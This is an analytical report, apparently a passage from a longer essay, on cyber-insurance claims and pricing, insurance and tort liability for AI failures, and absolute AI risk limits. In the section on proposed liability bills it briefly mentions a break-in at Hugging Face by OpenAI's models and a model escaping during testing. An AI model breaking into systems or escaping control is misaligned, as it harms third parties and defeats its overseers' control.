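The number of claims reported to US-based insurers rose by almost 40% in 2024, while the number of policies hardly changed. In 2025, claims rose another 20%, to 56,323, but policies rose 33%. Claims per 1,000 policies therefore rose from just under 8 in 2023 to nearly 11 in 2024, then fell to just under 10 in 2025.

The fall in 2025 doesn't show that companies became safer, because most of the new policies were endorsements, which rarely lead to a claim. In 2024, endorsements made up 55% of policies but only 5% of the claims that insurers closed. The rise in 2024 may partly reflect a change the NAIC made to its reporting form that year.

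Claim counts also exaggerate the number of costly breaches. In 2024, insurers closed 28,555 claims without payment and 9,941 with payment. More than a third of the unpaid claims fell under excess policies, which pay only when a loss exceeds the limit of another policy. A company that notifies all its insurers about one incident can add several claims to the total.

Data from individual insurers and brokers also varies. Woods (2026), in *AI Is Changing Cybercrime*, writes that the overall frequency of claims at Coalition, the insurer where he is a researcher, stayed fairly stable from 2022 to 2025. Claims for email break-ins were the exception, rising 30% in late 2025. Clients of the broker Lockton reported about 20% more incidents in 2025. Ransomware accounted for 16% of those reports but about 75% of what insurers paid, so the number of claims can change without a similar change in their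 total cost.

The insurer Chubb's figures for companies with at least $1 billion in revenue show the same problem. Claims fell from about 15 per 100 policies to about 10, while the average claim doubled from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per policy | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Average claim | $2.2 million | $4.4 million |
| Average loss per policy | $330,000 | $440,000 |

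These companies had a third fewer claims, but losses per policy were a third higher. Chubb's average claim for small and midsize companies fell from $215,000 to $142,000.

The US loss ratio, which depends on the number and size of claims and the price of cover, rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) reports AM Best's finding that this was the highest since the ransomware surge of the pandemic. An 8% price cut would explain the whole increase with no change in losses (48.7 / 53 ≈ 0.92). If US insurers cut prices by more than that, losses per dollar of cover fell. This estimate is rough because price cuts affect premiums gradually, as policies renew.

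The 53% may also prove too low. Claims from people outside the insured company, such as customers who sue over stolen data, rose 30% in 2025 and take longer to settle. Lockton reports that claims on policies sold in 2023 and 2024 are costing major insurers significantly more than they expected. One year's ratio can also mean very little for a single insurer. Starr's, for example, fell from 96% in 2024 to under 4% in 2025.

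### Prices after the autumn attacks

Marsh's clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Satter (2026) reports in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* that companies that help victims recover were overwhelmed.

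If the incidents were independent, random variation would almost never produce a gap as large as 105 against 48. But they may not be independent, because one flaw in a widely used product could affect many clients at once, and two fortnights are too few to establish a trend. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada, attributed a significant number of the incidents to attackers' use of AI. She said the main causes of the increase included the speed and scale of AI adoption and companies taking longer to contain attacks.

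The latest prices are from just before the surge. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026) reports Marsh's figures for July to September 2026. Global cyber prices fell 4%, their 13th quarterly fall in a row. US prices were flat after a run of declines, so the US market had stopped softening before October. Any reaction to the attacks will show up first in fourth-quarter prices.

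Insurers would have good reason to react if the surge lasted. If the number of claims doubled for a year and their average cost stayed the same, a loss ratio of 53% would become 106%, and insurers would lose money even before paying their own expenses. In February 2026, Lockton's head of cyber warned that losses from earlier years could make prices swing again in 2027, though he expected any correction to be milder than the one in 2020.

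### Why prices fell while claims rose

Abundant capital is the best-supported explanation. The broker Howden put claims and expenses at an average of 70% of cyber-insurance premiums (the combined ratio). That leaves insurers 30 cents of every premium dollar before investment income, and profits of that size attract competitors. Lockton describes new underwriting agencies, a new syndicate and aggressive growth targets. In 2025, insurers also placed more than $1.3 billion of cyber catastrophe bonds, which let outside investors take on part of the risk.

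Prices for other kinds of insurance support the same conclusion. In the third quarter of 2026, global cyber prices fell 4%, commercial insurance prices as a whole fell 5%, and property insurance prices fell 10%. Insurers' attitudes to breaches can't explain the fall in property insurance prices.

Better protection may have helped too. The NAIC notes that insurers look favourably on companies that invest in controls, and that average ransom payments by US clients of the broker Aon fell 77% in 2024. Chubb's lower claim frequency among large companies is also consistent with this. But Verizon found that companies had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws attackers are known to use, down from 38%. Insurance Journal reports FBI figures showing that US losses from cybercrime rose from about $16 billion in 2024 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, although these include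 losses that no insurer covers.

Insurers reacted strongly to losses in 2020 and 2021, and Swiss Re links the steadier US prices of 2026 to pressure on insurers' profits. The idea that insurers have simply grown used to breaches therefore fits the record least well, since it predicts that they would stop reacting to losses. In 2025, however, an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month, and Dyson reports that such incidents did not push prices up, partly because some of the victims had little or no insurance. Insurers responded by designing new cover for small suppliers that lose income when a large customer shuts down. In June 2026, a portfolio manager at the insurer QBE was comfortable with prices but expected the market to respond if claims stayed this frequent.

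Insurers seem to set prices partly by looking at one another. In the UK, prices for companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion had fallen 19%, and Marsh's head of cyber placement there said colleagues were describing "a bit of a bloodbath". An insurer that charges what it thinks the risk is worth will lose customers to one that charges less, regardless of what either believes about breaches.

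Better data could separate the three explanations.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Capital is abundant | Insurers' own estimates of expected losses stay the same or rise, and they accept a smaller margin |
| Insured companies are better protected | Losses per dollar of cover fall at the same companies after they add controls |
| Insurers have grown used to breaches | Insurers lower their estimates of expected losses, or drop requirements, without a fall in claims to justify it |

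The most useful figures, insurers' own loss estimates at the time they quote a price, are in private files. Regulators could ask for them.

### Fixed requirements or a ranking?

Insurers apply both absolute and relative standards. They refuse some applicants who lack particular controls, and use scores and discounts to distinguish among the rest. *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts security investments* (Woods and Simpson, 2018) cites evidence that cover can depend on an applicant's security, and that applicants may earn a discount by adopting controls the insurer chooses.

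A rule such as "no cover without multi-factor authentication" is fixed in one sense, because an applicant can't satisfy it by showing that its competitors lack the control too. But it isn't an absolute standard, because it requires a precaution without limiting the risk that remains. Rules like this also become outdated. Woods found that attackers often exploit a newly published flaw within 24 to 48 hours, so a 72-hour deadline for fixing one may now be too long. San Jose warned in *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask* (November 2026) that insurers' questions were falling behind the ways ransomware gets in.

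Rankings have a different weakness, which is that they only compare companies with each other. Insurers often scan a company's network from outside and score the results. Taylor Fry's *Effective cyber hygiene* describes a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found these scans most useful for identifying the worst 20% of risks. A company's revenue and industry were better predictors of how often it would claim. An insurer that rejected only the worst fifth of applicants would still reject a fifth if every company became safer, and would accept companies it had once rejected if they all became less safe.

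Competition among insurers can weaken either method, since a company that dislikes one insurer's conditions can go to another. Dyson quotes underwriters who say they still decline business when the price is too low. According to IOA's *2026 Midyear Cyber Market Outlook* (2026), companies that show good security can easily get as much cover as they need. Neither source shows how little security a company can now have and still get cover.

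Lower prices also reduce the reward for better security. Suppose a control would halve the 2% risk in the earlier example, and the insurer would halve the $33,300 premium to match. The company would save about $16,700 a year. After the 11% price cut, it would save only about $14,800. A control costing $15,500 a year would be worth buying before the price cut but not after, even though it prevents the same losses.

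### Do the required controls reduce claims?

Some security controls are clearly associated with fewer claims, but there is much less evidence that requiring them reduces claims. *A meta-review of security control effectiveness* (2024) combined academic and industry studies. The most effective measure was attack surface management (finding and reducing the systems that outsiders can reach), followed by installing security updates promptly. Companies also made fewer claims if they moved their email to the cloud or avoided certain suppliers of VPNs, which give staff a private connection to the company's network from elsewhere. The results for multi-factor authentication were mixed, although it protected individual accounts.

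Team Cymru's *Coalition's Daniel Woods on What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Security Controls* describes his team's analysis of forensic reports on incidents among Coalition's 100,000 policyholders. Half of ransomware incidents began at a VPN or firewall, and in 40% to 60% of those, the attackers used stolen passwords rather than exploiting a software flaw. Companies with one type of Cisco firewall had five times the claim rate of their peers. An insurer that asked applicants only whether they had a firewall and a VPN would therefore give them credit for products associated with more claims.

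Preparation seems to help a little. *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* (Recamara) reports that the broker Marsh McLennan examined 12 controls that insurers commonly assess, and found that companies that rehearse their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. In the earlier example, this would lower the annual risk from 2% to 1.74% and the expected loss by $2,600.

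These are all correlations, and a company that rehearses attacks probably also has a larger security budget and better staff. Marsh McLennan also relied on companies' self-assessments. Many insurers do the same, because applicants usually apply by filling in a questionnaire, as *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms* (Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2017) explains. An insurer could get stronger evidence by offering a free security control to a random half of its new clients and comparing their claims with those of the rest.

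Insurers often keep applications and claims in separate computer systems, according to RAND researcher Sasha Romanosky in Insurance Times' *Combining application and claims data can help insurers identify the best security controls*. An insurer that can't connect the two can't use the data it already has to learn whether clients who said they had a security control later had fewer breaches.

In *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore consider whether insurers could do some of a regulator's work by assessing companies, prescribing controls and helping after an attack. They identify market pressures that limit this. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), while arguing for a federal reinsurance programme, told the US Treasury that cyber insurance is not improving companies' security behaviour. The claims data supports a narrower criticism,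 that insurers have done too little to find out which precautions work, though they have the means.

### Insurance for AI failures

Most insurers have not said whether they would pay for a loss caused by AI. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (Romanosky and Celine Robinson, September 2026) examines the policy documents that insurers file with US regulators. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes three positions.

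| Position | Examples | What a company using AI can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude AI losses | Berkley's exclusion covers nearly every use of AI, including what executives say about it | To bear the loss itself |
| Cover them explicitly | Munich Re covers errors such as bias and false output; AXA XL covers poisoned training data | Payment within the stated limits |
| Say nothing | The largest group | Possible payment, and a greater chance of a dispute |

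RAND identified the silent group by elimination, and an insurer can take different positions in different kinds of policy. The filings also come only from "admitted" insurers, which wrote just 28% of US cyber premiums in 2025, though their share of other insurance may differ.

An insurance policy that doesn't mention AI gives a company little reason to be careful with it. If the insurer doesn't ask how a client uses AI agents, the client pays the same premium whether or not a person checks the refunds its agents issue. Excluding AI failures from the policy creates a stronger incentive, because the company has to pay for them itself, but the people harmed may get nothing if it can't afford to. An insurer that explicitly covers AI could set conditions and adjust the price to the precautions a company takes, provided it knows which precautions matter.

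Exclusions may become much more common. Verisk's ISO unit, which writes standard wording used in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These apply to claims for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted them. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that filings of such exclusions have risen, but their effect may not be clear until companies renew their policies.

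CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal" when they could be setting standards that companies must meet to get cover. It cites a finding by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, that generative AI fails three of nine traditional tests of whether a risk is insurable and strains five more. Abraham and Sharkey think such worries are exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that many liability policies that don't mention AI already cover it, and they expect explicit AI cover to start small and grow, as cyber insurance did. Swiss Re notes that AI models often fit the definition of a computer system in existing cyber policies. If they are right, many companies have more protection than the debate over exclusions suggests, although insurers may not have charged for it.

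Past cases give insurers little help in pricing AI risks. RAND examined a database of 249 lawsuits over generative AI, and 60% concerned intellectual property or improper training by developers. In a separate database of 713 incidents, 84% involved misinformation or deepfakes. Neither database contains many of the cases a typical business would want to insure against, such as an AI agent paying out the wrong refunds. The price also depends on whether a company is legally liable for such a mistake.

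RAND also warns that many companies depend on the same few AI models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with the 2% chance of a $1 million loss from the earlier example. It collects $33.3 million in premiums and expects to pay $20 million in claims. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed premiums in fewer than one year in 100. But if every client uses the same model, and one flaw in it causes all 1,000 losses at once, the insurer owes nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $1 billion in the other. The average loss is still $20 million a year, but premiums based on that average would leave the insurer unable to pay when the flaw appeared.

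## Do courts judge a company by what others do?

Courts usually treat other companies' precautions only as evidence of what is reasonable, so a company can be liable even if its whole industry is equally careless. One exception is medical malpractice, where courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors do. Another comes from state laws protecting companies that follow a recognised security framework. A company may also benefit if people come to expect less of a product. Courts have decided few AI cases, but in one, a judge gave weight to evidence that the developer led its industry.

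In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the defendant was less careful than the court requires, a level called the standard of care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. The table applies one test to each, using American rules.

| Kind of liability | Does a company escape if everyone else is equally careless? |
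|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | No, though common practice counts as evidence in its favour |
| Medical malpractice, under the traditional rule | Usually, if the profession accepts the practice |
| Negligence in a state with a safe-harbour law | Only if it followed a recognised framework |
| Product liability, judged by alternative designs | No, if a safer design was feasible |
| Product liability, judged by consumers' expectations | Possibly, if people already expect the danger |
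| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | No, but an activity may stop qualifying once it becomes common |

### Tugs without radios

The leading American case on custom, meaning the precautions that companies in an industry usually take, is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge off New Jersey.

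Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of a radio forecast. The crews of the two tugs missed that forecast, and another that evening predicting worse weather, because the only radios on board belonged to the masters and didn't work. One master admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast.

Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable for not providing radios, even though only one company had fitted them to its tugs. He reasoned that a suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable and very useful. He wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt new devices, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

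That famous sentence goes further than the case required, because neither court had to hold a company liable for omitting something that everyone else omitted too. Hand added that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, so the court could side with the more careful owners. The trial judge, by contrast, had held the owner liable because he thought radios were already regular equipment, according to LexPlug's *The Tj Hooper*, a summary for law students.

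In 1843, a judge held the owners of a schooner liable after it broke loose in Provincetown harbour with nobody aboard and hit another ship, even though leaving vessels unattended was the custom there.

Custom can also count against a company. Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters* reprints *Trimarco v. Klein*, a 1982 New York case about a tenant hurt by the ordinary glass of his bathtub enclosure. His lawyers showed that shatterproof glass was becoming standard, and a jury awarded him $240,000. New York's highest court agreed that the jury could consider this evidence of custom, though it ordered a new trial for another reason. A landlord who changed nothing could therefore become negligent as others adopted safer glass.

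### The Hand formula

Hand explained how a court can judge a precaution without relying on custom in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (*P*), the loss it would cause (*L*) and the burden of preventing it (*B*). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

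B < P × L

When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, *P* is the reduction in probability. Suppose a company that runs AI agents for banks could spend $2 million a year on better isolation, which would cut the yearly chance of a $500 million loss from 3% to 2%. The saving is

0.01 × $500 million = $5 million a year

Leaving out the isolation is therefore negligent, even if no competitor has it. The $500 million includes losses to customers and strangers.

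The formula doesn't limit how much harm can remain. If removing the last 2% of risk would cost $12 million a year and prevent $10 million in harm, the company is allowed to leave that risk in place. People harmed by it get nothing in a negligence case, because the company was careful enough. So although the negligence standard doesn't depend on what competitors do, it isn't an absolute standard.

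Hand allowed custom some role even in this case. He required an attendant only during working hours and said that custom might be the right guide to whether someone had to stay aboard at night.

A jury may also turn to custom when it can't estimate the probability. In the example, the isolation is worth buying if it cuts the yearly risk by more than 0.4 percentage points ($2 million / $500 million). If experts' estimates of the reduction range from 0.1 to 1 point, the formula gives no clear answer, and evidence of what other companies did may decide the case. Courts may therefore rely on custom most when a technology is new and poorly understood.

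### Why courts treat doctors differently

In medical malpractice cases, a doctor who followed accepted practice has traditionally had a good defence. Judges doubted that juries could weigh the merits of treatments, and trusted doctors' training and professional duties to keep standards up.

The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey*, decided in Washington State in 1974. Eye specialists there did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, which can cause blindness. The test was simple and harmless, and the court held the defendants negligent as a matter of law for not giving it to a patient under 40. Few courts went that far, but the law professor Philip Peters found in 2000 that about a dozen states had openly stopped treating medical custom as binding.

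In *AI Malpractice* (2024), another law professor, Bryan Choi, considers whether AI developers should have the protection doctors have had. He thinks a standard based on professional custom suits essential services whose experts disagree about the right methods, and that much ordinary software work qualifies. But he argues that AI is not yet essential in the same way, so strict liability suits it better for now. Later, he would apply ordinary negligence where experts can agree on basic precautions and the professional standard where they can't. His reason for waiting will weaken as hospitals, banks and offices come to depend on AI.

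### What counts as reasonable security

American law often requires "reasonable" data security without defining the term. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against practices likely to cause consumers substantial harm they can't reasonably avoid, if the benefits don't outweigh the harm. The FTC said in 2014 that it doesn't require perfect security, and that a breach alone doesn't prove a violation. What is reasonable depends on the sensitivity and amount of the data, the size and complexity of the business, and the cost of available tools.

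A federal appeals court confirmed the FTC's authority in 2015, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham. Hackers had broken into its systems three times and taken the card details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that the company had stored card numbers in readable form and allowed easily guessed passwords. The court described the legal test as weighing the probability and size of the harm against the cost of stronger security, which is close to the Hand formula. Under that test, Wyndham could not have defended itself by showing that other hotels' passwords were equally weak.

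Under the law on electronic payments, who bears the loss when thieves empty a business customer's account can depend on whether the bank's security was "commercially reasonable". To decide this, the court must consider, among other things, the procedures in general use at similar banks. In 2009, thieves sent about $589,000 from the account of Patco, a construction company in Maine. The bank's software had marked the payments as unusually risky, but nobody checked them. An appeals court ruled in 2012 that the bank's security was unreasonable, partly because many other banks had adopted stronger checks. The bank would have had a better case if the other banks had been equally lax.

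Government agencies have also tried to make "reasonable" more specific. In 2016, California's attorney general said that a company lacked reasonable security if it had not adopted every applicable item on a list of 20 controls. That list succeeded the SANS list that many of the security chiefs interviewed in 2015 used to set priorities. The attorney general's view did not bind the courts, but it shows how a list that companies use to copy one another can become a legal minimum.

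The FTC ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a reasonable security programme, but in 2018 an appeals court found the order too vague to enforce. The FTC then had to be more specific, and its later orders have named particular measures, such as multi-factor authentication. These orders are easier to enforce, but they can become outdated, as insurers' requirements do.

Most private lawsuits over security breaches end in dismissal or settlement, so courts have rarely decided after a trial whether a company's security was reasonable. Companies learn more about the standard from settlements and regulators' orders than from judgments.

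### Protection for following a framework

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company a defence to negligence claims over a data breach if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. These frameworks include NIST's and the list of controls that California's attorney general used. When the publisher revises a framework, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

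Under these safe-harbour laws, courts compare a company with a written framework instead of with its competitors. Other companies' carelessness doesn't protect a careless company, but a company that follows the framework may escape liability even if it omitted a cheap precaution. If the framework doesn't include the $2 million isolation for AI agents, a company in Ohio could leave it out and still have a defence, although it would be negligent under the Hand formula.

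Utah reduces this problem by denying its defence to a company that knew of a specific threat, failed to act in time and then suffered a breach because of it. Texas's protection is narrower, shielding smaller businesses only from punitive damages, which are extra sums awarded to punish bad conduct. Safe harbours can still raise standards if many companies would otherwise have no security programme. Their effect depends on whether the framework requires more than companies already do.

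A proposed Illinois law on AI, SB 3444, would require much less than Ohio does, where companies must conform to a framework that someone else wrote. The bill, which OpenAI supported, would protect developers from liability for certain very large disasters if they had published the required safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Every developer could therefore be negligent and still avoid liability for these disasters.

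### When is a product defective?

American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the alternative-design test, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most states emphasise the first test, a few keep the second, and some use both.

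The medicines assistant from the first section shows how the alternative-design test differs from a comparison with competitors. It causes 50 serious injuries per 10 million questions, and its competitor causes 80. If checking every dose against a medical database would reduce its injuries from 50 to 20 at little cost, a court could find the assistant defective even though it is the safest one on sale.

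A manufacturer may reply that its design was "state of the art", which can mean either what other manufacturers were doing or the best that was feasible. The second is a much stricter standard, because the first lets a backward industry use its own practices as a defence. Connecticut's highest court chose the stricter meaning in *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool Co.* (1997), a case about shipyard workers injured by vibrating tools. It also held that victims need not always present an alternative design.

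The European Union's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion the same year about Europe's version of the defence, which protects a manufacturer if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The court held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced that was accessible, whatever the industry's usual practice.

### Europe's new rules for software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes clear that software is a product, including AI systems and software that people use online. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The new rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

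A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning after release and any relevant cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after release because of its updates, or because it failed to supply updates needed for safety.

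The victim doesn't have to prove negligence but must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can presume the defect or the link if the victim shows that it is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. It can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule or the company refused to disclose relevant evidence. These presumptions matter for AI because a victim can rarely examine the model.

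A company cannot defend itself under the directive by showing that the rest of its industry is equally careless. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the company need not match its safest competitor. The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A company that loses money because its supplier's AI agent pays out the wrong refunds would usually have to rely on its contract with the supplier to recover it.

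### Do expectations fall as failures become common?

The level of safety people are entitled to expect can fall as failures become common, but only if the court gives weight to what people know and accept. The American consumer-expectations test is more vulnerable to this because it depends on what an ordinary consumer would expect. In *American Tobacco Co. v. Grinnell* (1997), for example, the Texas Supreme Court held that the general health risks of smoking had long been common knowledge, which defeated some of a smoker's claims. It did not hold that the danger of addiction was common knowledge.

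The European wording refers to what people are "entitled" to expect, which may be more than they do expect. Two English cases under the earlier directive show how much this distinction can matter. In 2001, a judge held that patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions could recover compensation because the public had not accepted that risk and was entitled to expect clean blood. The patients won even though doctors knew that some blood carried the virus and at first had no way to detect it. In 2018, another judge compared a type of metal hip implant with the other implants available when it was introduced. The patients lost because they could not show that it was significantly more likely to fail than the others.

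The second approach is relative, so its test becomes easier to pass if the comparison products get worse. The first approach would protect the victims of AI failures better, but the judge who used it still treated the public's acceptance of a risk as relevant. The case would have been harder for him if everyone had known about the infected blood and accepted transfusions anyway.

AI products are moving towards that situation. Most people who use a chatbot have seen a warning that it makes mistakes. A court could take their continued use as acceptance, but it may only be resignation, as it is for many customers after data breaches. The new directive partly protects against this mistake. According to its preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and the safety required by law stays the same however little the public expects.

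### The first chatbot cases

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a judge in Georgia considered both OpenAI's warnings and other companies' practices. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and did not publish it. The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 for several reasons, including its repeated warnings about errors and unchallenged expert evidence that it led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters had not shown what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

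Leading the industry therefore helped OpenAI, but the ruling doesn't mean the leader is always careful enough. The cargo owners in the tug case could point to a company that already had radios. Someone suing the most careful developer has no such example, and needs an expert to show that an unused precaution was feasible and worth its cost.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey warn in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) that developers may substantially increase their liability if they don't follow the industry's leading safety practices. A safeguard that one company publishes can therefore become evidence against companies that don't use it.

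When a Canadian tribunal ruled on a mistake by Air Canada's website chatbot, it did not consider how other chatbots performed. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. In February 2024, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. It also rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling shows that a deployer can be liable for a model's mistake.

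In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a 14-year-old user. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the app's design was defective.

### Proposals for stricter AI liability

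Weil (2024) argues in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that developers of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for the harm those models cause. Under that rule, a company in the earlier example that had bought the isolation would still have to pay for the remaining 2% risk, at an expected cost of $10 million a year. It would have a reason to run fewer agents or look for better safeguards that no court would have known to require.

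American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. They are less likely to consider an activity abnormally dangerous if it is in common use. If training powerful models became routine at hundreds of companies, a developer could argue that it was no longer abnormally dangerous in the legal sense, even if it was as dangerous as before.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would avoid that argument by declaring the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and could not defend themselves by saying that a model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. A companion bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would classify the models as products and authorise joint liability among the companies that supply and use a model, so that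 a victim could recover the full sum from any of those responsible.

Strict liability might lead a developer to withhold useful products, because it would pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, while much of the benefit of its models goes to other people. Strict liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If the company in the example had only $100 million, it could pay no more than that toward a $500 million loss. The isolation would then save it just $1 million a year, less than the $2 million price, so strict liability would not persuade it to buy.

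In Congress, the strongest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican published as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is an example of such an action. Under a rule based on what the model did, the victim would not have to prove that OpenAI's precautions were worse than anyone else's. The rule would help victims less if the final law let developers avoid liability by showing reasonable care. The word "unintended" may also exclude attacks in which a model does what a criminal asks.

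An earlier outline of the bill included civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Another proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care but override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If that duty worked like ordinary negligence, courts would again have to decide how much weight to give to common practice.

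Europe's new directive doesn't make a company liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service, so it may not cover a model that escapes during testing. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made negligence by AI companies easier to prove. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents have renewed the debate about who is responsible for harm during testing.

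### "Others would have caused it anyway"

A company that weakens its safeguards to match a competitor's may argue in court that the harm would have happened anyway. Courts normally ask whether the victim would have escaped harm but for the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues use asbestos to show how this test can fail. A worker spends time at five mines, none of which protects him, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. If any one mine had protected him, the other four would still have made him ill. Each mine's owner can therefore truthfully say that its carelessness made no difference, and if the court accepts this argument from all five, none of them has to pay damages.

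Some courts reject this argument. In a related case in 2002, workers who had inhaled asbestos at several employers could not prove whose fibres had caused their cancer. Britain's highest court held that they only had to show that an employer had materially increased the risk. Similarly, when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, many American courts hold each person who negligently started a fire liable.

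Williams and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning could apply when several AI models contribute to one person's injury, for example by generating intimate images of someone without consent. It would also undermine the argument of the three developers who each have an 80% risk and claim to add only 3.2 percentage points, because courts that hold every contributor responsible don't let any of them treat the others' carelessness as fixed.

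The case is different if a criminal used only one company's model but could have used a competitor's. The competitor contributed nothing to the harm, and courts generally look at what actually happened. Someone who burns down a house can't escape liability by proving that another arsonist was on the way. The victim of an AI-assisted attack would still have to show that the model helped and that the developer should be responsible for a crime someone else committed. Both may be harder to prove than that the criminal had no other model to use.

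A company that lowers an existing safeguard makes a victim's case against it easier to prove. Williams and colleagues point out that the company can hardly call a risk unforeseeable after guarding against it. The earlier safeguard also shows that the precaution was feasible, and the company's records may reveal what it cost. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, similarly allege in their suit against OpenAI that the company relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm before his death. OpenAI disputes this. If OpenAI ever used its marginal-risk clause, a victim's lawyer could start by citing the public announcement that the clause requires.

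## Can absolute risk limits be set for AI?

A government could write an absolute limit on AI risk into law, but for most catastrophic risks nobody could yet show convincingly that a model met it. Limits on what a model can do are easier to check, though not always easy. Holding every company to the same capability limits could stop standards from slipping, but the remaining risk might still be too high. Current laws in the United States and Europe define the disasters that companies must consider, but don't set a maximum acceptable probability for them.

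### What a limit needs

An absolute limit needs a unit of harm, an acceptable level, a way to estimate the risk, and someone independent to check the estimate. Aircraft certification has all four, while AI has parts of each.

A risk limit has to specify a period and a scope. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of American rocket launches. The rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. Later rules set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. If each category of AI risk had its own limit and companies could define the categories, they could double their allowance for a danger by splitting it in two.

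Acceptable levels of risk vary widely between industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits ranging from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion. A yearly risk of 1 in 10 million would be acceptable under British rules for transporting dangerous substances, but 100 times too high under Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Copying limits is hard for AI because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry.

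### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

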